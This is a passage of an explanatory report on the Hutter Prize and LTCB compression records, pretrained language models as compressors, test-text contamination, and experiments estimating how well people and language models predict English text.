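A program can also combine the two approaches by storing a small trained network that keeps learning during compression. *tufazip* (He, 2026) starts with a network of 34 million weights, trained beforehand and stored at low precision in 4.33 MB. The program copies the network's two trained layers to make a twelve-layer network of 163 million weights, which then learns during compression. The whole package is 105,388,353 bytes. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* gives 105.98 MB for an earlier version that learned everything during compression. If nothing else changed between the versions,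 storing the trained network shortened the rest of the package by about 4.9 MB, for a net reduction of only 0.6 MB.

### The records

The dates and sizes for the prize come from the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The first row for each file is a starting point that earned no award.

| Date | Contest and file | Program | Total size (bytes) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
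| March 2006 | Prize, enwik8 | paq8f | 18,324,887 | 1.466 |
| September 2006 | Prize, enwik8 | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 1.366 |
| May 2007 | Prize, enwik8 | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 1.319 |
| May 2009 | Prize, enwik8 | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 1.276 |
| November 2017 | Prize, enwik8 | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 1.223 |
| July 2019 | Prize, enwik9 | phda9 v1.8 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | Prize, enwik9 | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
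| July 2023 | Prize, enwik9 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | Prize, enwik9 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | Prize, enwik9 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |
| Leader in March 2026 | LTCB, enwik9 | nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 0.858 |
| Leader in November 2026 | LTCB, enwik9 | cmix-neif 2.0 | about 89,350,000 | 0.715 |

Bits per byte drop by almost 0.3 between November 2017 and July 2019, but only because the test file changed from enwik8 to enwik9. On LTCB, phda9 v1.8 scores 1.20 bits per byte on enwik8 and 0.93 on enwik9 with the same code. The longer file gives a program more text to learn from, and its later part is also easier to compress. Gzip's ratio improves from 36.4% to 32.3% because of the easier text alone, since gzip uses only the previous 32 kilobytes and cannot benefit from a longer file. A forecaster who joined the two series into one curve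 would count the drop as progress.

For most of the period, records fell slowly. In 2020 nobody beat the new enwik9 baseline, and from January 2021 Hutter relaxed the target by 5,000 bytes a day so that someone would eventually win. But between March and November 2026 the LTCB record fell by about a sixth, a reduction that had taken prize entrants eleven years on enwik8. The leading result, at 89.35 MB, is still larger than the 75 MB that Hutter derives from Shannon's lower figure for human prediction.

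According to Tom's Hardware, tufazip's first version ranked second on LTCB when He submitted it in early September, and its improved version ranked thirteenth on 19 November. All twelve programs above it combine a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with older, hand-built models. The leader took 49 hours on four cores of an AMD server processor, while tufazip took more than a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs. So the most successful recent entries have added neural networks to context mixing instead of replacing it, and they have not needed the most hardware.

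Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries to the prize and offers a tool that rebuilds and checks them automatically. The prize's June 2026 page still listed fx2-cmix as the record. The new programs also build on one another. For example, *cmix-obias* modifies another submission, cmix-lex, which builds on fx2-cmix and, through it, on PAQ.

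It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to other English text. The prize's rules allow a program to fail on every file except enwik9, and some of the techniques suit only this file. *fx2-cmix* lists among its changes a new order for the Wikipedia articles and a special transformation of Wikipedia's format, alongside more general language processing. Fraser (2026) suspects in a January talk, *The Hutter Prize*, that recent entries are heavily overfit to enwik9, though he sees no sign of this in PAQ8. Running the new programs on a different billion bytes of text would show how much of the improvement carries over, but only for programs that can accept another file.

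### Pretrained language models as compressors

The contests exclude large models pretrained on English text. Delétang and colleagues tested such models by connecting them to an arithmetic coder. They kept the weights fixed, so the models could adapt to a text only by using the part they had just processed. They compared Llama 2 and three sizes of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, with ordinary compressors and with small transformers trained on enwik8.

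Besides enwik9, the researchers used recordings of people reading books aloud and small greyscale patches of photographs. They converted both to plain bytes and gave them to the language models as if they were text. Each dataset was a gigabyte, split into 2,048-byte pieces because the models could not take in much more at once. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. The last column adds two bytes to the compressed size for every model weight.

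| Compressor | Photographs | Speech | enwik9 | enwik9 with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, on pieces of 2,048 bytes | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 62.2 | 24.9 | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 54.7 | 23.6 | 10.2 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 48.0 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

The largest Chinchilla model compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size, or 0.66 bits per byte, although it started afresh every 2,048 bytes. It also compressed photographs more than the image format PNG, which reached 58.5%, and speech more than the audio format FLAC, which reached 30.3%. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the model than its results table does, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech, but the model beats both formats on either set of figures.

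Chinchilla was trained on text, so Delétang and colleagues attribute these results to in-context learning, meaning that the model learns the patterns in an image or a recording from the bytes it has just read. The small transformers, which lacked this ability, compressed Wikipedia well but roughly doubled the size of the photographs, because they assigned very low probabilities to bytes that are rare in English text.

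Counting the weights reverses the ranking. The largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 GB, so its total is 140 times the size of the file. Ordinary compression of the weights hardly helps. Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a 38-million-parameter transformer and reduced their size by only 8%. They also trained transformers of many sizes and found that, for each amount of text, the total falls as the model grows, then rises once the extra weights take up more room than they save. The best model size is larger for larger files.

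More recent work has tried to get similar results from much smaller models. *Nacrith* (2026) combines a pretrained model with context modelling and compresses enwik8 to 11.74% of its size, or 0.939 bits per byte. FineZip, an earlier program of this kind, reached 1.024 bits per byte with a model 60 times as large. The prize's last record for enwik8 was 1.223, but that figure includes the size of any information about English stored in the program, while the *Nacrith* figure excludes the model's weights.

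Language-model researchers also report scores on enwik8, but they usually train a network on most of the file, often going over it many times, and measure bits per character on a held-out part. Bellard warns against comparing these scores with his own, which are averages over the whole file, including the beginning, before the network had learned anything. The research scores also leave out the network's weights, which a real compressed file would have to include.

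### Test text that the model has already seen

Delétang and colleagues report that Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Most of the articles in the 2006 dump still existed in some form when DeepMind collected that data, so the model had probably been trained on a later version of much of enwik9. Its 8.3% result therefore partly measures memorization. Memorization cannot explain the results on photographs and speech, which were very unlikely to be in the training data, but those results do not show how much worse the model would have done on an encyclopedia it had not been trained on.

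A network that learns during compression has no such advantage, because it must predict each passage before training on it. If it only memorises what it has read, it will do badly on the next passage. Hutter considers this a better protection than the usual division into training and test data, which fails if the same text appears in both. He suggests that large pretrained networks may look better than the prize's records only because their training data included the test text. The size rule also protects against this problem, since memorised text takes up space in the weights.

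One can instead test pretrained models on text written after their training data ends. *Nacrith* reports a score of 0.723 bits per byte on a document published after that cut-off, and presents this as confirmation that the gains do not come from memory. The result shows that the program can compress new text well, but a single document cannot show how much of the enwik8 score comes from memory. The document may also simply be easier to compress than Wikipedia, which is full of markup and foreign names. A stronger test would compare articles written before and after the cut-off that are similar in subject and style, using an older compressor to check that they are equally hard to compress.

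*Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) reports on a contest with hidden test data, and concludes that hidden tests and outside datasets are important for judging whether a compressor works on files its author did not have. Hutter chose a public file partly because no one can be sure that a secret file has not leaked. Testers can also use text written after a model was trained, but newer models may have trained on that text. To compare models from several years, testers therefore need text more recent than all of the models' training data, and they have to run the old models again on each new test. If they instead compared the scores each model got on new text at its release, they could not separate changes in the models from changes in the text.

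### Should the weights count?

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, accepts that the size rule prevents memorisation, but argues that it has made the prize irrelevant to modern AI. His main evidence is a calculation. Suppose one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits for every byte of text. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the larger model pays for itself only after

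8 × 10¹² / 0.01 = 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or 800 terabytes of text. On enwik9, the same saving of 0.01 bits per byte would pay for just 1.25 MB of extra program.

The same calculation gives a less extreme result for an existing model. By the scores above, the largest Chinchilla model saves about 0.19 bits per byte compared with nncp v3.2. If it saved as much on other text, the total saving would equal the size of its weights, 140 GB, after about 5.8 terabytes of text, nearly six thousand times the size of enwik9. The true figure would be higher, since nncp would keep learning over such a long text. Delétang and colleagues likewise estimate that, when the weights are counted, large models need terabytes of test data before they achieve any compression.

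Branwen adds that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, apart from providing test files. He takes nncp's rise to the top of LTCB as a sign of what happens when a contest drops hardware limits. The November 2026 standings only partly support him. Every program near the top contains a transformer, as he would expect, but the leader runs on an ordinary processor and also relies on hand-built models.

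His replacement benchmark would prevent memorisation by testing models on text written after they were submitted, instead of by counting model size in the score. Entrants could train on any public text and would then submit a frozen model. Perhaps once a month, the organisers would run all the models on the same hardware and score how well they predicted the edits made to Wikipedia since the submissions. The organisers might first remove vandalism and edit wars.

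Branwen would also give every entrant the current champion's predictions. Any model could match the champion by copying them, so its score would be the number of bits it saved beyond that. A larger model that made the same predictions as the champion would score zero. He thinks this would stop entrants from using their computing power to relearn what the champion already predicts, and would reduce the advantage of size alone.

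Hutter's FAQ describes two ways large models could compete under the present rule. They could learn during compression, or the contest could use a much larger body of text. Learning during compression avoids adding the weights to the compressed size, but it takes more computing time because every decompression repeats the whole of the training. Delétang and colleagues tested their models with fixed weights for this reason. With a larger body of text, even a model the size of Chinchilla would need terabytes before the space it saved made up for the size of its weights, and few contestants could process that much.

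Hutter defends the hardware limits partly because he wants people without much money to be able to take part. He mentions a successful contestant who had to cycle to another computer because his own had too little memory. He also argues that GPUs favour methods that do the same operation on many numbers at once, which discourages other ideas. He writes that the prize is for better algorithms, and that someone who can afford a thousand times more computing power would improve the score without finding a better algorithm.

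The two men disagree mostly about what to measure. With the size rule, the score measures how well a program can learn English and facts about the world from a single gigabyte of text, starting with almost nothing. If a pretrained model's weights are left out of its score, the score measures how well the model predicts after reading far more text than any contestant could submit. Someone interested in efficient learning has reason to prefer Hutter's measure. But progress in large language models has come mainly from more data and larger networks, and a benchmark that penalizes both on a gigabyte of text will miss most of that progress.

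Branwen's contest would detect that progress, but it would give forecasters little to extrapolate. Each score would measure the gain over the previous champion on one month's edits, and news is harder to predict in some months than in others. To plot progress in fixed units, the organisers would also have to test every past champion on the same text.

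## How well do people predict text?

Forecasting when machines will predict text as well as people do requires a score for people. The most quoted one is Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, from an experiment he published in 1951 to measure the entropy of English. Statistical tables gave him 4.03 bits per character from the frequencies of single letters, 3.32 from pairs and about 3.1 from groups of three, but he had none for longer groups. So he used a person as the predictor, since an English speaker already knows which words, idioms and sentences are likely.

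### Shannon's guessing game

In the simplest version of the game, the subject guesses each letter of an unfamiliar passage once, then learns what it was. In Shannon's example, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69%. Most errors came at the beginning of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

In the version that produced the famous range, the subject guesses each letter until they get it right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. One subject guessed 79 of 102 letters on the first try and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for another 8.

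These numbers contain the same information as the text. Shannon asks the reader to imagine an exact twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Someone with only the numbers could recover the passage by asking the twin to guess and, wherever the number is 3, taking the third guess. The twin plays the same role as the decoder's copy of the predictor in arithmetic coding. The text and the string of numbers therefore have the same entropy, but the numbers are easier to study because most of them are 1.

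For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random samples of 15 letters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*, reduced to his 27-symbol alphabet. The subject could consult tables of letter frequencies, a list of common words and a dictionary. In a similar test, Shannon gave the subject 100 letters of preceding text. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) state in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon's wife was the only subject. In his paper, Shannon thanks her and a colleague, B. M. Oliver, for help with the experiments.

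| Letters already known | Right on the first guess (%) | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 4 | 51 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 67 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 13 | 72 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The first row comes from letter frequencies, and the others from the subject's guesses. More context helped, though the results are noisy. The upper bound rises from 1.7 to 2.1 between the rows for 13 and 14 letters, even though an extra letter of context can't make English less predictable.

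### Two bounds from one set of guesses

Let qᵢ be the fraction of letters that the subject found on guess i. Shannon proved that, for a subject who always guesses the likeliest remaining letter, the entropy at that length of context lies between

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i and Σ qᵢ log₂ 1/qᵢ.

Suppose a subject guesses 100 letters and never needs more than four attempts. The counts here are invented.

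| Guess | Letters found | qᵢ | Term in the lower bound | Term in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.80 | 1 × 0.70 × 0 = 0 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.100 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.05 | 3 × 0 × 1.585 = 0 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.05 | 4 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.400 | 0.216 |
| Total | 100 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.022 |

The entropy is between 0.50 and 1.02 bits per character, and guessing more letters would not close the gap if the fractions stayed the same. Mahoney explains the two bounds as the results of opposite assumptions. The upper bound assumes that every letter is equally hard to predict, so the chances are always 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The lower bound assumes that each letter is a choice among equally likely options, whose number varies from letter to letter. In the example, 70 letters would be certain, 10 would be a choice between two letters and 20 would be a choice among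 four. Both assumptions produce the counts in the table. Neither is true of English, because the first letter of a word is harder to predict than the last and the options are rarely equally likely.

Mahoney later tried to locate the true value between the bounds by having a computer model play the game, since one can calculate a model's entropy directly. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, he supposed that the true value for English is less than 60% of the way from the lower bound to the upper, or less than about 1 bit per character on Shannon's range. The model used only letters, and Mahoney expected a model with words and grammar to give a lower value.

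### What the 0.6 is a bound on

A program could compress the text to about 1.3 bits per character, Shannon's upper figure, if it had a twin of the subject who made the same guesses. Its probabilities would be the overall frequencies with which the first, second and third guesses were right. No one in the experiment achieved the lower figure of 0.6, and the guesses don't provide a method for reaching it.

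The figure of 0.6 may not be a true lower bound, because the proof assumes an ideal guesser and people are not ideal. For example, someone who doesn't recognise the digits of π would need anywhere from one to ten guesses for each digit, about equally often. The formula would then give a lower bound of 3.32 bits per digit, although a short program can predict every digit. Shannon acknowledged that his proof did not cover human guessing. But his rough calculations suggested that, for ideal guessing, the formula's result is far enough below the true entropy to more than make up for human mistakes. He was "reasonably confident" of both bounds, apart from sampling errors.

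The other weakness is that the bound applies only to predictions from 100 letters of context. A reader who has finished ten chapters knows names, topics and habits of style that 100 letters cannot convey, so the entropy with unlimited context may be lower than 0.6. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) describes how the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg redrew Shannon's plot on logarithmic scales in 1990 and concluded that the entropy of English is zero. Hilberg proposed that the information in a text grows roughly with the square root of its length. Four times as much text would then contain only twice as much information, and the average per letter would keep falling towards zero. Dębowski considers this dubious because it makes long texts almost completely predictable. He finds it more reasonable to modify the formula so that the average falls towards a positive constant.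 Shannon's data cannot show which formula is right because they stop at 100 letters.

### Betting on the next letter

A correct first guess shows which letter the subject thought most likely, but not how likely. A subject who is 99% sure of the correct letter and one who is 40% sure can both get it in one guess. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, measured subjects' confidence by having them bet on the next letter.

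The subject starts with a capital of 1 and, before each letter, divides all of it among the 27 symbols. The bet on the correct symbol pays 27 times the stake, and the subject loses the other bets. Dividing the capital evenly therefore leaves it unchanged. If the subject puts a fraction b on the correct symbol, the capital grows by a factor of 27b, so after n letters it is

S = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ.

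Taking logarithms gives

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S = the average of log₂ 1/b.

The right-hand side is the subject's average surprisal when the bets are treated as probabilities, and the same quantity determines the size of a compressed file. If a subject bets 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of the capital on the three letters that occur, the capital grows from 1 to about 886. The base-2 logarithm of 886 is 9.79, or 3.26 per letter, and subtracting 3.26 from 4.755 leaves 1.49 bits per character.

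In the long run, the best strategy is for subjects to divide their capital among the possible next letters in proportion to the probabilities they believe. Any other division adds the KL divergence between beliefs and bets to the expected surprisal, so the capital grows more slowly. A subject who bets everything on one letter loses all their capital if that letter is wrong. If the subject knows the true probabilities, the result converges to the entropy of the text as the text gets longer. A subject with wrong probabilities gets a higher result, which is still an upper bound on the entropy.

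In one experiment, twelve subjects bet on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*. They had the preceding text of the book and spent about five hours each. They scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character, with an average of 1.59. In another experiment, two subjects bet on 220 characters from a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30.

Cover and King also combined the twelve subjects' bets into a weighted average, which scored 1.25. This was better than any individual's score because people make different mistakes. Suppose one subject gives two successive correct letters probabilities of 0.9 and then 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and then 0.9. Each subject averages 1.74 bits per letter, but the average of their bets is 0.5 both times, which scores 1 bit per letter.

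The lecture notes *Information Theory* (Tune, 2013) give a different figure for the same text, 1.34 bits. This figure corresponds to the average of the subjects' capital, which depends almost entirely on the best player. If the other eleven had lost everything, the average would be a twelfth of the best player's capital, which would raise the result by only (log₂ 12) / 75, or 0.05 bits, from 1.29 to 1.34.

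With only 75 letters, a single surprising letter can noticeably change the average. A letter on which the subject had bet less than 1% of the capital adds about 7 bits to the total, which raises the average by 0.09 bits per letter. The best of twelve scores may also be partly due to luck.

Betting also introduces error because, as Mahoney observes, people tend to give unlikely outcomes too much probability. If a subject is sure of the next letter but bets 1% of the capital on each of the other 26 symbols, only 74% remains for the correct one, a loss of 0.43 bits. A subject who did this on every easy letter would score badly even with excellent knowledge of English.

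### Other experiments with people

Other researchers repeated Shannon's guessing game before and after Cover and King's experiment, and Ren and colleagues summarise two of these studies. In one of them, from 1968, Jamison and Jamison tested two subjects with 100 letters of context, using 50 phrases for one subject and 40 for the other, and got upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67.

Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998) first tested one subject on 100 phrases of 64 characters from *Scruples II*, a romance novel by Judith Krantz. The upper bound on entropy fell to about 1.6 bits per character with 32 characters of context and did not improve with more. They then gave eight people phrases from four books, and the upper bounds at 32 characters ranged from 1.62 to 3.00. This wide range makes it hard to summarize human prediction with one number.

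Ren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, reduced them to Shannon's alphabet, and asked participants to guess each letter until they got it right. Participants were allowed as many guesses as the sentence had characters, so only someone who made no mistakes could finish. The 683 participants made 172,954 predictions. Their first guesses were right less than 20% of the time at the start of a sentence and nearly 80% of the time after about 100 characters. This supports Shannon's finding that people use long contexts and counts against the result from *Scruples II*.

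Ren and colleagues directly measured upper bounds as low as 1.407 bits per character, at the 70th character. They fitted a curve to the results for shorter contexts and extended it to unlimited context, which gave 1.393. Two other curves gave 1.353 and 1.573, and they rejected 1.573 partly because it was higher than a value they had already measured.

Their final estimate of 1.22 uses only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter on average. They argue that entropy measures how predictable a text can be, so careless participants should not count. However, each session was one person working on one sentence, so this selection also favours easy sentences and lucky runs, and they calculate the estimate from those same guesses. Participants could also have searched for the sentence online. Both problems would push the estimate down, so 1.22 is weaker evidence than the size of the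 experiment suggests.

Because the experiment was large, Ren and colleagues could check how reliable small samples are. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the sessions and recalculated the upper bound for unlimited context from each.

| Sessions in each subset | Average estimate | Range containing the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.340 | 1.124 to 1.467 |
| 500 | 1.405 | 1.349 to 1.455 |
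| 1,000 | 1.412 | 1.383 to 1.438 |

Small samples underestimate entropy on average because they miss rare events that add to it, such as a letter that takes fifteen guesses. Shannon had 100 observations for each length of context, so his figure of 1.3 bits may be too low for the text he used. Chance could also have moved it by more than a tenth of a bit.

Ren and colleagues also wanted to repeat the betting experiment, but most participants gave up because they had to set odds on 27 characters for every letter.

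| Experiment | Method | Text | People | Upper bound (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | Guesses | Biography | 1 | 1.3 |
| Jamison and Jamison, 1968 | Guesses | Not stated | 2 | 1.63 and 1.67 |
| Cover and King, 1978 | Bets | Biography | 12 | 1.29 to 1.90; pooled 1.25 |
| Cover and King, 1978 | Bets | Popular psychology | 2 | 1.26 and 1.30 |
| Moradi and colleagues, 1998 | Guesses | Romance novel | 1 | 1.6 |
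| Moradi and colleagues, 1998 | Guesses | Four books | 8 | 1.62 to 3.00 |
| Ren and colleagues, 2019 | Guesses | Newspaper | 683 | 1.41; 1.22 from the best sessions |

### Early machine estimates

In the 1990s, researchers began to estimate the entropy of English with computer models instead of people. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, built a model at IBM that predicted each word from the two before it. They trained it on 583 million words and tested it on the Brown Corpus, which has 500 samples of American prose from 1961, about 6 million characters in total. Their upper bound was 1.75 bits per character. Predicting the words took 1.61 of those bits, and spelling unknown words, capital letters and spacing took the rest.

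Brown and colleagues' model captured so little grammar or meaning that it seemed "almost moronic" to them, and they thought people would probably predict better. Kontoyiannis, in a note from the same decade, asked why humans were "so much more" efficient than machines at estimating entropy. But the model's figure of 1.75 was not comparable with Shannon's range, because Brown and colleagues predicted all 95 printable characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation, and took their test text from hundreds of sources, while Shannon used one biography.

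Teahan and Cleary (1996) removed most of these differences in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*. They used prediction by partial matching, a compression method that counts which characters have followed each recent sequence. The method's published results were around 2.4 bits per character on a Thomas Hardy novel. Reducing a text to Shannon's 27 symbols improved compression by about 10%.

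They then scanned all six volumes of Malone's biography of Jefferson, the first of which Shannon had used, and tested their program on the last chapter of that volume (46,137 characters). With no prior training, the program scored 2.40 bits per character. After training on the rest of the biography, about 1.1 million words, it scored 1.60. Replacing the most common pairs of letters with single symbols reduced this to 1.49, and adding Jefferson's own writings to the training text reduced it to 1.46.

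That is close to Shannon's upper bound of 1.3, but Shannon never published which passages he had used. Cover and King did, and the program scored 1.73 on their passage. This was better than the worst of their twelve subjects, but worse than the best and well behind the subjects' pooled result. Teahan and Cleary concluded that machines could already perform within the human range. They doubted that methods working only with characters would improve dramatically, since people could use meaning and context that the programs lacked.

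The program had the advantage of training on five more volumes by Malone, published between 1951 and 1977, but the people had more experience of English in general. Using estimates of how many words children hear each day, Teahan and Cleary calculate that a 30-year-old has heard between 35 million and 550 million words.

### What counts as a human score

Comparing a machine's score with Shannon's 1.3 puts the person at a disadvantage. The machine's score comes from the probabilities it gave, while Shannon's calculation treats every letter as equally uncertain because the guesses don't show when the subject was sure. The subject may have had much better probabilities than 1.3 implies. Betting removes this problem, but the score then also depends on skill at stating probabilities. A subject who should be 99% sure but bets 90% loses 0.14 bits on each such letter, and most letters in English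 are easy to predict.

Practice might reduce that loss. The subjects in these experiments had little of it. Cover and King's twelve subjects predicted 75 characters each, while a compressor adjusts its probabilities after every one of a billion bytes. People's scores under these conditions don't set an upper limit on how well a trained person could do.

Prediction scores also depend on the text. Shannon reported that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry generally led to poorer scores than ordinary literary English. A threshold of 1.3 taken from a biography may therefore be too strict for a test on news and too lenient for one on simple fiction. Hutter's target of 75 MB for the Wikipedia file has even less support. It comes from multiplying 0.6 bits by a billion bytes of mixed text and markup, but 0.6 was a lower bound for text using 27 symbols, and no person had achieved that score.

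## Do language models predict text better than people?

Shannon's range is too wide to show whether a modern language model predicts text better than a person. His 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character is equivalent to a token perplexity of 6.5 to 58, if a token averages 4.5 characters. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured perplexities between 12 and 29 for three small language models on a large mixed collection of text. These fall within Shannon's range, so the models could be either better or worse than people.

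A more precise figure, a word perplexity of 12 for people, has a weaker basis. In 2020 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro compared it with 20.5 for GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, which suggested that people predict text much better. Shlegeris and colleagues trace the 12 to a 2017 study whose participants rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) rather than predicting text. The researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a score. They fitted a cubic curve relating this score to perplexity for several early language models, then extended it far beyond the best of them to estimate human perplexity. The figures of 12 and 20.5 also came from different test texts.

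### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris and colleagues, most of whom were then at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, had people and models predict the text of the same web pages. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version of their paper in 2024.

In their first experiment, 60 people played a guessing game on a website for $30 an hour. The players were staff and advisers of the lab, and members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. Each player read a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the single most likely next token. The website then showed the correct token, and the player guessed the one after it. The researchers left out the 6.3% of questions whose answers were line breaks or fragments of special characters, which players could not enter.

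The players made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a freely available model with 125 million parameters, did better than every player.

Some of the models might have seen the test pages during training. To check whether this mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on text from their training collection and on text held out from it. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 57.9% on the training text and 58.0% on the held-out text, so memorisation probably does not explain its lead.

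Goldstein, Zada and colleagues found a smaller gap in predicting whole words (*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, 2022). They divided the transcript of a 30-minute podcast into six segments and recruited 50 people for each. Participants saw up to ten words at a time and typed the next one. Those who started partway through had first listened to the story up to that point. OpenAI's older model GPT-2 could use up to 1,024 preceding tokens.

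The average participant guessed 28% of the words correctly. Always guessing "the" would have scored 6%. The most common guess among the 50 people was right for 36.8% of the words, and GPT-2 was right for 36.0%. Both were right for 27.6%, and the most common guess was right for another 9.2% that GPT-2 missed.

| Predictor | Text and unit | Right on the first guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person, Shlegeris and colleagues | Web pages, tokens | 29 |
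| GPT-3 | Web pages, tokens | 56 |
| Average person, Goldstein and colleagues | Podcast, words | 28 |
| Most common guess of 50 people | Podcast, words | 36.8 |
| GPT-2 | Podcast, words | 36.0 |

Pooling predictions improved the result here, as it had for Cover and King's gamblers. The 28% is the average of the individual scores, although Shlegeris and colleagues cite it as the score of a group of 50. GPT-2 therefore beat the typical participant and did about as well as the group's pooled predictions.

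### Estimating human perplexity

Perplexity is calculated from probabilities, but people cannot state one for each of about 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary, and asking them only for the probability of the right token would reveal it. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore asked a second set of players to compare two tokens at a time.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the right one is "hay". A player thinks "grass" is twice as likely as "hay" and "feed" half as likely. The ratios, counting 1 for "hay" itself, add up to 3.5, so the player's probability for "hay" must be 1/3.5, or 0.29. In general, if h(x) is the player's probability for token x and y is the right token,

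h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y), where r(x, y) = h(x) / h(y).

With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 comparisons for each passage. The researchers instead had GPT-2-small, the version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, draw about ten alternatives. It draws token x with probability g(x), so they divided each ratio by g(x) to stop the model's favourite tokens from counting too heavily:

h(y) ≈ 1 / [(1/n) Σ r(x, y) / g(x)].

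They then calculated, in bits, how far the human probability fell below GPT-2-small's on each of 120 passages, and added the average to GPT-2-small's known loss. This method assumes that all the players have the same probabilities.

Because the alternative tokens are drawn from GPT-2-small, a player who believed that the model wrote exactly like people would have no reason to favour either token and would answer 50% every time. The scoring rule corrects for this by multiplying the reward for each token by the probability that GPT-2-small gave it. If h(x) and g(x) are the probabilities that the player and GPT-2-small give to token x, then to the player, the chance that x is the real token and y the drawn one is proportional to h(x)g(y), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(y)g(x). The rule multiplies the first by g(x) and the second by g(y), so both contain the factor g(x)g(y),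 which cancels. The best answer is then h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)), whatever the player thinks of the model. For example, a player who gives x a probability of 0.3 and y a probability of 0.1 does best by answering 75%.

Fifty-four people took part, and the estimate used 1,640 comparisons. The estimated human perplexity was higher than the models', even when the researchers repeated the calculation with random halves of the players. They published the estimate only as a point on a graph. They concluded that people are worse than GPT-2-small at judging how likely one token is compared with another. Their abstract names GPT-2-large among the models that beat people, but their description of this experiment lists only the small and medium versions.

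The estimate has errors in both directions. Drawing only a few alternatives tends to miss the rare ones that would add most to the sum, which makes any predictor look better than it is. When the researchers tested the method on a very small model whose loss they knew, the estimated loss was up to 0.5 bits too low with about 40 alternatives. The players had far fewer, so this error favours people in the comparison.

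Players could choose only from eleven values between 1% and 99%, which can make them look worse at prediction than they are. Suppose GPT-2-small gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and draws an alternative to which it gives a probability of 0.001. A player who agrees exactly with the model should put the odds at 500 to 1 but can go no higher than 99 to 1. If the other nine draws all repeat the right token, this one answer makes the player look half a bit worse than the model on that passage. The researchers partly corrected for this by rounding the models' answers to the same eleven values.

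Some players also found the scoring system hard to understand, and Shlegeris and colleagues question whether they played optimally. The researchers think human perplexity was high partly because players had difficulty stating probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do badly at this game, but it can't measure human perplexity precisely enough for a forecaster to use as a threshold.

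### Is the contest fair?

People normally read words, but the players had to predict tokens. To test the effect of this, Shlegeris and colleagues recalculated accuracy using only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably, perhaps partly because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. In the perplexity experiment, keeping only whole words did not change the conclusion. After peer review, Roger considered the original results slightly overstated, but he remained confident that people do far worse than even the smallest models in practical use.

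The players had also had little practice. People call Go programs superhuman by comparing them with professionals who have trained for years and are the best of a large population, but nobody has trained that long to predict tokens. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored only 26% to 32%. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people might beat a small model with enough practice, but even the best would be very unlikely to beat a much larger one. Five hours is too short to test how far practice could take people, though a trained player would have to nearly double the average score to match GPT-3.

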